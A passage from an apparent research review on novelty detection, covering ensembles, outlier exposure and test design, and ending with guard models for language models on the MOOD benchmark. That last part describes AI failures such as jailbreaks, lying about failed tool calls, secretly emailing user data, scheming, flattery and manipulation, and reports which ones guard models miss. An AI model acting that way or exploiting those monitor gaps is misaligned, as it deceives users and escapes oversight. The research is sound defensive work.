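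More normal data can also reduce disagreement. Li and colleagues took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation, which describes the layer's plausible weights with a bell curve. Averaging over this curve is like averaging over a very large ensemble. As they added training data, the curve narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single layer with the best-fitting weights. With unlimited normal data, all the plausible layers would agree even on images unlike any in the data. Li and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a model's weights is the wrong quantity for detecting novelty.

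Linear regression shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Suppose a developer fits many linear models, each to its own sample of n normal examples. For large n, the variance of their predictions for an input with features z is about

(σ²/n) zᵀC⁻¹z

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and C is the average of zzᵀ over normal inputs. The factor zᵀC⁻¹z resembles a squared Mahalanobis distance and doesn't depend on n. Four times as much data therefore halves the standard deviation of the predictions for every input, but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. A detector that used only disagreement could compensate with a lower threshold. A score based on total uncertainty could not, because the average part doesn't shrink and eventually hides the disagreement.

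The argument is also weaker for whole networks than for a linear layer on fixed features. A network that recognises digits by colour and one that recognises them by shape fit the coloured digits equally well, however many examples the developer collects. The two could disagree on new inputs, but ordinary training doesn't produce an ensemble that contains both.

### How much independence is worth

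How much a second detector helps depends on whether it misses the same inputs as the first. In the earlier example with means of 0 and 2, a single detector with a 1% false positive rate has a threshold of 2.33 and a recall of 37%.

Suppose the developer has two such detectors and flags an input if either one does. To keep the total false positive rate within 1%, each detector gets a rate of 0.5%, which requires a threshold of 2.58. Each then catches 28% of the novel inputs. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of the novel inputs, so together they catch 48%. If they always agree, they catch only 28%, fewer than one detector would catch with the whole 1% to itself. The difference grows with the number of detectors:

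| Detectors sharing a 1% false positive rate | Threshold for each | Recall if errors are independent | Recall if detectors always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.58 | 48% | 28% |
| 10 | 3.09 | 77% | 14% |

A calibration set can reveal part of this problem. If two detectors also agree on normal inputs, their combined false positive rate is only 0.5%. A developer who measures this rate can lower both thresholds to 2.33 and recover the 37% recall. But two detectors can have independent false alarms and still miss the same novel inputs, for instance because both lack a feature that would distinguish them. The combined false positive rate is then 1%, as the developer expected, and recall is 28%. The developer can't tell from normal data whether recall is 28% or 48%.

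### Shared errors in language models

Evidence from language models suggests that independent errors are a poor default assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

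Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

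Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the probability that two models agree when each answers according to its own probabilities, and c_exp is the probability that independent models with the same average probability on the right answers would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. κ would be 0 if they agreed only as often as independent models.

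Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Similarity also affects how models grade other models. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, a model's similarity to the judge predicted a higher grade after adjusting for accuracy.

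Kim and colleagues' 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so a developer can't read figures like this as the share of one model's errors that a second model would fail to expose. Suppose one model makes 100 errors and a second model answers 70 of those questions correctly. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the other 30, comparing their answers exposes 82 errors and misses 18. This helps explain why a second model can still be a useful verifier. The share missed rises if the second model makes more of the same errors.

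Both studies concern answers to exam questions. They give a developer reason to doubt that models from different companies fail independently, but they don't measure how often two detectors miss the same novel input.

### Training models to disagree

If every member of an ensemble learns the same simple feature in ordinary training, a developer can change the training so that the members learn different ones. The main methods train all members to label normal data correctly but disagree on other, unlabelled data.

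Agree to Disagree trains its networks one after another. With two classes, the second network h₂ minimises

classification loss on normal data + α × A(h₁, h₂) on unlabelled data

where α sets the weight of the second term. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the first class, the agreement penalty for one input is

A = −log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks choose different classes when each samples its answer. If both give the first class a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives it 10% instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

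Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simple model that this can lead the two networks to use different features. In the training data, colour and shape both match the label, and the first network has learned colour. The unlabelled data contain every other combination of colour and shape. The second network then minimises its loss by using shape alone. In the experiment with coloured digits, the method raised accuracy on randomly coloured test digits from 12.3% to 90.2% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution.

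The choice of unlabelled data can greatly affect accuracy. In another test, each picture paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. Ordinary networks learned only the digit and did no better than chance when the photograph determined the label. Agree to Disagree raised accuracy from 50% to 73% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but only to 58% when the unlabelled photographs showed other objects. Pagliardini and colleagues also acknowledge that if the unlabelled images are easy to recognise as foreign, the second network can copy the first on normal images and reverse its answers on foreign ones. The networks then disagree about images like the unlabelled ones, but there is no reason to expect them to disagree about other novel images.

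To test detection, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles gave many of the novel images a top probability above 90%. Ensembles trained with Agree to Disagree gave most of them a top probability below 70%, and accuracy on the normal classes fell only from 92% to 91.2%. This is encouraging, but the unlabelled images were everyday objects and animals, very similar to those in the test images.

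In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several output layers, or heads, and make the heads' predictions on unlabelled data as close as possible to statistically independent. This does not reward two heads for always giving opposite answers, because one answer would then determine the other. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, so that they disagree about a cow in a desert. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

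This method aims to find a classifier that works on new data, not to detect novelty. In tests where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly in training, it used four labels from the new data and beat two other methods that used 128. To detect novel inputs, a developer would keep all the heads and use their disagreement as the score, but the unlabelled data must already contain something like the cow in the desert.

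Țifrea and colleagues designed their method for novelty detection. It needs a labelled set of normal data and an unlabelled batch that mixes normal and novel inputs, such as a week's X-rays from a hospital where a new disease may be spreading. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and make several copies.
2. Choose a different class for each copy, and give that class as the label to everything in the unlabelled batch.
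3. Train each copy further on the labelled data and its relabelled batch, and stop when its accuracy on separate normal data starts to fall.
4. Score each input by the average difference between the copies' class probabilities.

The copies learn the arbitrary labels on normal inputs slowly, because most of those labels contradict the correct labels on similar inputs. They learn the arbitrary labels on inputs from a new class early, because nothing contradicts them. If the further training stops at the right point, the copies agree about normal inputs and disagree about novel ones. If it stops too early, they also agree about novel inputs, and if it stops too late, they disagree about normal inputs, which causes false alarms.

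In the tests below, half of each dataset's classes were normal and the other half novel.

| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary ensemble → trained to disagree | Normal images flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 → 0.95 | 31% → 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 61% → 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 65% → 59% |

Half the images in each unlabelled batch were novel. The method also worked with a wide range of smaller proportions, but Țifrea and colleagues say it doesn't suit real-time use or very rare anomalies. If ten inputs in a million are novel, a batch of 10,000 will usually contain none.

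*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) removes the need for additional data. During training, its method finds difficult examples in the training set and encourages the networks to disagree on them. The method outperformed many other detectors on ImageNet when it used the networks' diversity as a score. But difficult normal images may differ from novel ones, so this method too depends on an assumption about what novel inputs look like.

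| Method | Data needed beyond the labelled normal data |
|---|---|
| Deep ensembles | None |
| Rubinstein and Scimeca | None |
| Agree to Disagree | Unlabelled data with familiar features in new combinations |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | Unlabelled data from the new conditions, and a few labels to choose a head |
| Țifrea and colleagues | An unlabelled batch that contains some of the novel inputs |

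### Combining detectors with different features

Combining detectors that use different information is another source of variety. Two scores from the same network may not be different enough, as Li and colleagues found when they added the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability. An ensemble of guard models failed for Feng and colleagues, who combine a guard model with an OOD detector.

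The best way to combine two detectors depends on how novel inputs affect their scores. The table below uses the worked example with independent errors and a total false positive rate of 1%. The developer can flag an input if either score is above 2.58, or average the scores and set one threshold.

| Effect of novel inputs | Recall, flagging if either score is high | Recall, averaging the scores |
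|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise by 2 | 48% | 69% |
| Only one score rises by 2 | 29% | 18% |

Averaging is much better if both detectors respond, because it adds up moderate evidence from each, but if only one responds, averaging dilutes its evidence with noise from the other. A developer who knew which detector would respond would use it alone and catch 37%. Developers can use normal data to set the threshold for either rule, but not to find out which rule is better.

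In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) predict when YOLOv8, an object detector that finds and labels the objects in a picture, will miss a person. They combine its features with those of DINO, a different kind of network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. They leave both networks unchanged and train a smaller one to turn the features into two lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the lists point in similar directions when YOLOv8 found everyone in the picture, and in different directions when it missed someone. The monitor accepts a picture if the cosine of the angle between the lists is above 0.843.

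The design is meant to raise an alarm by default. If the two networks' features for a novel picture were random directions in 64 dimensions, their cosine would be near 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, and a value above 0.843 would be extremely unlikely. The features aren't random, though. Both networks may respond to an unfamiliar picture much as they respond to some familiar one, and the cosine can then still be high.

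In a test on ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the full set and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor's threshold was set on separate normal photographs to allow a false positive rate of 5%. Methods that looked for unusual YOLOv8 features barely improved on having no monitor, reaching at most 65.5%. However, they were trained only on pictures without missed people, while the new monitor was also trained on examples of failures.

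A classifier trained with the same failure labels on DINO's features alone reached 69.1%, and one trained on DINO's and YOLOv8's features together reached 83.7%. Combining the features therefore accounts for most of the improvement over DINO alone, and comparing angles adds little. DINO's contribution is hard to judge without a similar test of YOLOv8's features alone.

Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, and pictures of handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On average, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people in all these pictures and 34.2% of those in the pictures the new monitor accepted, so it still missed about two-thirds of the people in the accepted pictures. With the best of the other methods, which was based on distances to the nearest training examples, the average for accepted pictures was 32.8%.

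## How far do deliberately diverse probing inputs carry?

Probing inputs are unusual inputs that someone makes or chooses in order to train or test a detector. Several of the ensembles trained to disagree need such inputs to disagree about. A developer can also use them with a single detector, either to teach it what to flag or to measure how much it misses, which can't be measured with normal data.

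Developers can't use the same inputs to train and test a detector, because it may learn only to recognise the inputs it trained on. This happened to Lee and Kang's linear classifiers, which detected new images from the foreign collections used in training much better than images from other collections. A developer who tested such a classifier only on the familiar collections would badly overestimate how well it detects novel inputs.

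### Outlier exposure

The best-known way to train on probing inputs is outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It adds a second term to a classifier's usual loss:

E[−log p_y(x)] + λ E[−(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′)]

Here x is a normal input with correct class y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes, and λ weights the second term. That term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if the classifier gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. Training therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers, so the softmax baseline can detect them.

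Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers separate from the test data. For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from a huge collection of small web images.

| Normal data | AUROC, before → after exposure | Normal images flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 → 0.978 | 34.9% → 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 → 0.879 | 62.7% → 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 → 0.922 | 66.3% → 14.0% |
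| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 → 0.906 | 63.5% → 28.2% |

Some of the benefit carried over to inputs very unlike the outliers. A house-number classifier exposed only to natural images as outliers became better at detecting emojis. Exposure also raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++, a density model trained on CIFAR-10, from 0.158 to 0.758 on house numbers. Before exposure, the model had assigned higher probability to house numbers than to its training data.

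This can work because a classifier trained to separate normal inputs from outliers estimates the likelihood ratio, using the outliers to represent p(x | OOD). A sample of real inputs is still a guess about what will arrive, though usually a much better one than the uniform distribution that the low-density rule assumes.

Li and colleagues tested the method again in 2025 by training one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outliers from a collection called TIN-597. Training with outliers improved detection on most benchmarks of new classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because these look so different from natural images. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects shown under changed conditions. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of inputs may also give low confidence on an altered picture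 of a dog.

This drawback is easy to overlook because Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, and that accuracy doesn't measure how a classifier handles altered images. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the original classifier for its answers and using the exposed copy only as a detector, but would then have to run two networks.

### An extra class for everything else

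A developer can also train the classifier to put outliers in an extra class, "other", instead of training it to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues tried this with two normal classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". When tested on the remaining classes, the classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only if its training examples resemble the novel inputs that arrive later.

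A more recent paper, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), reports a much better result. Shah trained a classifier to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, plus an extra class made up of 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O. The classifier was not trained on the cars, textures or flowers used for testing, yet its AUROC was at least 0.999 on all three. The softmax baseline scored 0.482, 0.775 and 0.415 respectively, and outlier exposure scored 0.873, 0.933 and 0.826.

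The two results are compatible. Apple leaves differ from nearly everything else in similar ways, and Shah's outliers were varied enough for the network to learn those differences. Li and colleagues used only two kinds of outlier, and some of their test classes closely resembled a normal class. Flowers were the hardest of Shah's three test collections. Shah mentions that the system would also receive images of other crops in practice, but none of the collections consists of leaves from other crops, which would probably be harder to detect.

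Skin conditions are a harder case of this kind. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) treated 26 common conditions as normal, trained on 68 rare ones as outliers, and tested on 65 other rare ones.

| Method | AUROC on unseen conditions |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, no outliers | 0.721 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 |
| One extra class for all outliers | 0.756 |
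| A separate class for each outlier condition | 0.783 |
| The same, with an added loss for normal versus outlier | 0.794 |

Separate classes probably helped because the network didn't have to treat 68 very different conditions as one class. The added loss needed careful tuning. At ten times the weight used in the last row, the AUROC fell to 0.713, below the baseline. Even the best method improved detection only moderately, although the training outliers came from the same clinics and kind of camera as the test cases.

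### Why many examples of one kind are not diverse

A large collection of outliers can make a detector worse if the outliers are all alike. Suppose a detector uses two independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal inputs. Novel inputs of type A raise the first feature by 2, those of type B raise the second by 2, and those of type C lower the first by 2. All the detectors below have a false positive rate of 1%.

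| Detector | Recall on A | Recall on B | Recall on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the normal centre, no outliers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best detector for A | 37% | 1% | almost 0 |
| Best detector for an equal mix of A and B | 29% | 29% | 0.5% |

A million examples of type A would lead to the result in the second row, and a thousand more would not change it. Adding examples of type B improves detection of B, but the detector still does worse on type C than one trained on no outliers.

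Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found the same pattern in data on the misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. Training on one type of misuse raised recall on that type and a closely related type from almost 0 to over 93%, but reduced recall on two other types by more than 50%. Such losses were largest when the training anomalies resembled normal data. In tests on clothing images where tops were the normal class, training on shirts as anomalies hurt the detection of some dissimilar items, while training on sneakers did little harm. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a similar bias in a classifier of coloured digits trained with only blue anomalies.

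Large image networks can do much better than the two-feature example suggests. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained networks to separate one class of ImageNet photographs from random other photographs. With only 256 outliers, an ordinary classifier beat the best earlier methods, and a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 0.793. But the networks needed more outliers when the normal data contained many classes, and random photographs did little to help detect unusual textures or small manufacturing defects. The classifier also needed many outliers on simple images of digits and clothing, as the two-feature example would suggest.

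The number of categories that the outlier images cover matters more than the number of images. In Yao, Han and colleagues' *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024), using fewer images from the same 1,000 categories hardly affected detection. Using the same number of images from fewer categories clearly harmed it.

Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from increasing numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector finds novel inputs without flagging normal ones, rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, and then only to 85.3% with 50. Exposure to the web images gave 90.5% in their main experiment, so the levelling off probably showed only that further classes of the same sort added little, not that the outliers were diverse enough.

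Yao and colleagues define one set as more diverse than another if it contains all the other's kinds and at least one more. This definition can't rank a set of seals and spiders against a set of doughnuts and burritos. A developer could compare those sets by their spread in feature space, but would miss any difference the features don't capture. A more direct check is to leave out each kind in turn, train the detector on the rest, and test it on the omitted kind. If recall is much lower on the omitted kinds than on those used in training, then training on some kinds in the set doesn't prepare the detector even for the others. High recall on the omitted kinds still wouldn't show how well the detector handles kinds unlike any in the set.

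### Making outliers and widening their variety

Varied outliers are hard to collect, so many methods generate them. VOS, described in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), models the features of each normal class and samples outliers from the low-probability regions. NPOS does this without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. *BootOOD* also makes artificial outliers from normal features alone. These methods teach the detector where the normal data end, but they can't add distinctions that the features don't capture.

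Image generators can supply some knowledge from outside the system. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes Dream-OOD, which samples unlikely images from a generator guided by text, and BOOD, which pushes normal features across the classifier's decision boundary and turns the results into pictures. *GOOD* (2025) steers the generator directly towards unfamiliar images. All three still need a rule for what counts as unfamiliar, and that rule now contains the developer's guess about novelty.

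Early tests favoured real outliers over synthetic ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise as training outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other outliers. Outliers from a generator trained alongside a CIFAR-10 classifier raised its AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training on real web images raised it to 0.972. Generators have improved greatly since 2018, so the gap may be smaller now.

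Blending existing inputs is cheaper. MixOE, as *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, averages a normal image with an outlier and trains the classifier to be less confident about the blend. Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, blends two outliers:

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

The weight λ tends to favour whichever outlier the network still finds more normal.

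Yao and colleagues support diverseMix with a proof that more diverse outliers can lower, and never raise, an upper limit on the detector's error. Many detectors can fit the same training data. If keyboards and porcupines are normal and cups are the only outliers, a detector that flags only cups fits as well as one that flags everything except keyboards and porcupines. Adding hamsters to the outliers rules out the first detector. A new kind of outlier can rule out detectors that used to fit but can't add any, so the worst one left can't be worse than before.

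The proof assumes that normal and novel inputs never overlap, that every training outlier really is novel, and that the more diverse set contains everything in the less diverse one. It also only puts an upper limit on the error, so the actual error can rise while the limit falls. For diverseMix, Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind. The argument also requires that the blend not be normal, but it might be. For example, if a machine normally runs at 20 degrees, the average of outliers at 0 and 40 degrees is a normal reading. Blended photographs are less likely to cause this problem.

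The table gives FPR@95, the share of novel images accepted. ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet classes, with the other 800 as outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, no outliers | 59.0% | 80.3% | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.7% | 19.5% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| MixOE | 14.5% | 27.7% | 68.4% | 50.5% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% | 59.8% | 48.6% |

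diverseMix clearly did best on the CIFAR datasets, though part of its lead on CIFAR-10 came from using a different loss. On ImageNet-200 it improved on plain exposure only for far OOD images, and it still missed more than half of the near ones. Added variety doesn't always help, since MixOE did worse than plain exposure in three of the four columns.

Newer variants haven't removed these difficulties. *AOE* (2026) argues that training a model to give all classes equal probability on every outlier reduces the separation between normal and novel inputs. It proposes a milder target, which might soften a prediction of 90% and 10% to 75% and 25% instead of 50% and 50%. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers. Compared with plain outlier exposure, its method did better at one threshold,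 reducing FPR@95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but worse on average across all thresholds, with AUROC falling from 0.858 to 0.808.

### Testing on whole families

A fair test holds out whole families of novel inputs, because holding out individual examples leaves similar ones in the training set. Roy and colleagues split their rare skin conditions into three separate groups, with 68 conditions for training, 66 for choosing settings, and 65 for the final test. They needed the middle group because tuning a detector on the test families would fit it to them. No patient appeared in more than one group, and the groups had similar mixes of medical risk and skin type. The adjacent OOD test also holds out whole classes from one dataset.

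Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the same separation to sensor recordings and other time series, taking training outliers from different groups of data than the test outliers. On near OOD series, the added outliers raised their detector's AUROC only from 0.939 to 0.941. Their separate results for each family of data differed widely. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.996 on spectroscopic readings but 0.747 on audio.

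Test inputs also need checking by hand. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of the collections commonly used as novel data for ImageNet. An object from a normal class appeared in 59.5% of the images from one collection of scenes and 57.0% of those from a collection of species. A classifier that correctly recognises such an object is marked as having missed a novel image. Removing these images sometimes cut the apparent miss rate by more than half.

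Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this. It contains 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes, many of them similar to ImageNet classes. The best detector they tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. Such failures can be hard to see in an average. A detector that misses 98% of one class and 10% of each of the other 63 has an average miss rate of only 11.4%.

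NINCO includes 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white squares and noise. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Detectors should at least pass these sets, since a covered or broken camera could produce such images, but many that did well on natural photographs failed. With a network called ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. Some detectors rejected most single-colour images but accepted all the black ones, so results should be reported separately for each kind of input, even simple ones.

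### What a test without misses shows

Suppose a detector catches all 300 test inputs from one family. If its true miss rate for that family is m, the probability of no misses is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when m is about 1%. A higher miss rate would produce no misses less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n inputs without a miss, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. One miss in 300 inputs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

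The result applies only to that family. If the developer spreads the 300 inputs evenly over 20 families, each gets 15, and a clean result shows only that each family's miss rate is below 18%. NINCO has about 92 images per class, so a clean result there would limit each class's miss rate to 3.2%. Testing more families increases the chance that at least one limit is wrong. With 64 families and 300 inputs each, the limit has to rise from 1% to 2.4% to give 95% confidence that all 64 hold.

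The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the family. If the 300 inputs are 30 originals, each altered in ten minor ways, and the detector treats all versions of an original alike, then the developer has in effect tested only 30 inputs, and the limit is 9.5%. This matters especially for text, because a developer can easily produce hundreds of rewordings of one strange request. Feng and colleagues' experiment with more varied training data for a guard model bears on the related question of how much variety helps in training.

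Testing a detector on more families of inputs doesn't establish its miss rate for all future novelty because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues note, nobody can draw at random from the concepts that may turn up later. If a developer could draw 20 families at random from all those that will ever arrive, and the detector passed on every one, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 14% of all families. Once a developer has used a test's failures to improve the detector, those families have become training data, so the next test needs new ones.

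## How well do these remedies work when language models fail in unfamiliar ways?

A fair test requires kinds of failure that the guard model didn't see in training. These are hard to find for language models because companies train their guard models on vast collections of known failures and keep adding new ones. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted set that leaves out seven known kinds of failure. They use their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), to test ensembles, perplexity, feature distances and varied training data on the same task.

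### The MOOD benchmark

The restricted set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of requests to an AI assistant. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another graded how harmful each response was. They then fine-tuned pretrained language models on these labels to make guard models. The seven kinds of failure they left out are:

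- Jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- Deception about missing tools. For example, the assistant tries to create a playlist, receives an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool use, such as emailing the user's data to someone else while answering a question about prime numbers.
- Code with security flaws.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it.
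- Extreme flattery of the user.
- Controlling responses, which subtly steer the user into harmful behaviour.

A language model checked whether these failures were absent from the training set by comparing samples of the training conversations with a description of each failure. For most failures, it found matches in about 1% or fewer of the guard model's training conversations, but for controlling responses the figure was 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the checking model. If some matches were real, controlling responses were not entirely new to the guard model, which may be one reason it caught so many of them.

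The table gives recall for detectors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters. Each threshold flags 1% of normal safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | Ensemble of five guard models | Guard model + perplexity | Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | Guard model + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
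| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average, as published | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
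| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar failures as one of eight sets, so they overstate recall on unfamiliar ones. The guard model's average recall is 31.3% over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, compared with the published 38.8%. Adding both OOD detectors raises it to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain than in the published averages, but the combination still misses about three in five unfamiliar failures.

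The ensemble did worse than a single guard model. It uses the highest score from its five guard models, and Feng and colleagues found that the five scores were highly correlated, as often happens when ensemble members learn from the same data. With Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, however, the ensemble did slightly better than one guard model, averaging 25.8% against 24.0% on the unfamiliar sets.

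To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, Feng and colleagues add their scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar failures at a false positive rate of 1%, so they need no examples of unfamiliar failures to set it. However, if the guard model gives an unfamiliar failure a very low score, the OOD score must be extreme to push the sum over the threshold.

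Adding OOD detectors can help more than using a much larger guard model. On the unfamiliar sets, a Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 21.5%, and one with 32 billion averaged 28.5%. The smaller model reached 29.9% with both OOD detectors. But with the largest Gemma 2 model, adding both detectors raised the average only from 32.9% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

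### Why the detectors missed deception and insecure code

The guard model caught almost none of the deception about tools and none of the insecure code. Its training set labels ordinary, successful function calls as safe, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to treat all function calls as safe. In the playlist example, only the error message and the false reassurance distinguish the conversation from a harmless one.

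Perplexity misses such failures because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, with an average negative log probability of 2 per token. If five tokens had a value of 10 instead, the average would rise only to 2.08, and perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 8.0. If 200 tokens had a value of 4, as might happen in a response full of lavish praise, the average would rise to 2.8 and perplexity to 16.4. The false statement about the playlist may matter more to the user than the praise, but it raises perplexity less because it affects fewer tokens.

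The Mahalanobis distance depends on what the guard model's features retain. In a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, the features of normal test conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling responses also lay near this line. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away and gained the most from the distance in relative terms, but recall rose only from 0.6% to 3.6% for missing tools and from 0 to 3.2% for insecure code. Feng and colleagues think the features had lost distinctions that were irrelevant to the training set, as happens in classifiers trained on a single visual domain.

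Using the original pretrained model's features did not solve the problem. With Gemma 2 9B, the distance from those features at the last token gave an average recall of 32.1% on the unfamiliar sets, compared with 38.1% for the guard model's own features. Fine-tuning therefore helped overall in this case, even if it also removed useful distinctions.

Feng and colleagues also asked instruction-following models to score conversations against written principles. With Gemma 2 9B, this method caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, the best result for that failure, but only 50.1% of familiar failures. The model sometimes gave safe conversations very poor scores, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false alarms low.

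### More varied training data

Real guard models train on more kinds of failure than MOOD's restricted set contains, and enough variety might teach them to recognise new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues added MOOD's unfamiliar failures to the training set in two ways. First, they trained separate guard models, each with one additional kind of failure. For each kind, they counted the failures caught by at least one of the six guard models that had not trained on it. Second, for each kind, they trained a single guard model with the other six kinds added together. Both methods benefit from similarities between the kinds of failure, so a higher result for the single guard model would suggest that variety itself helps.

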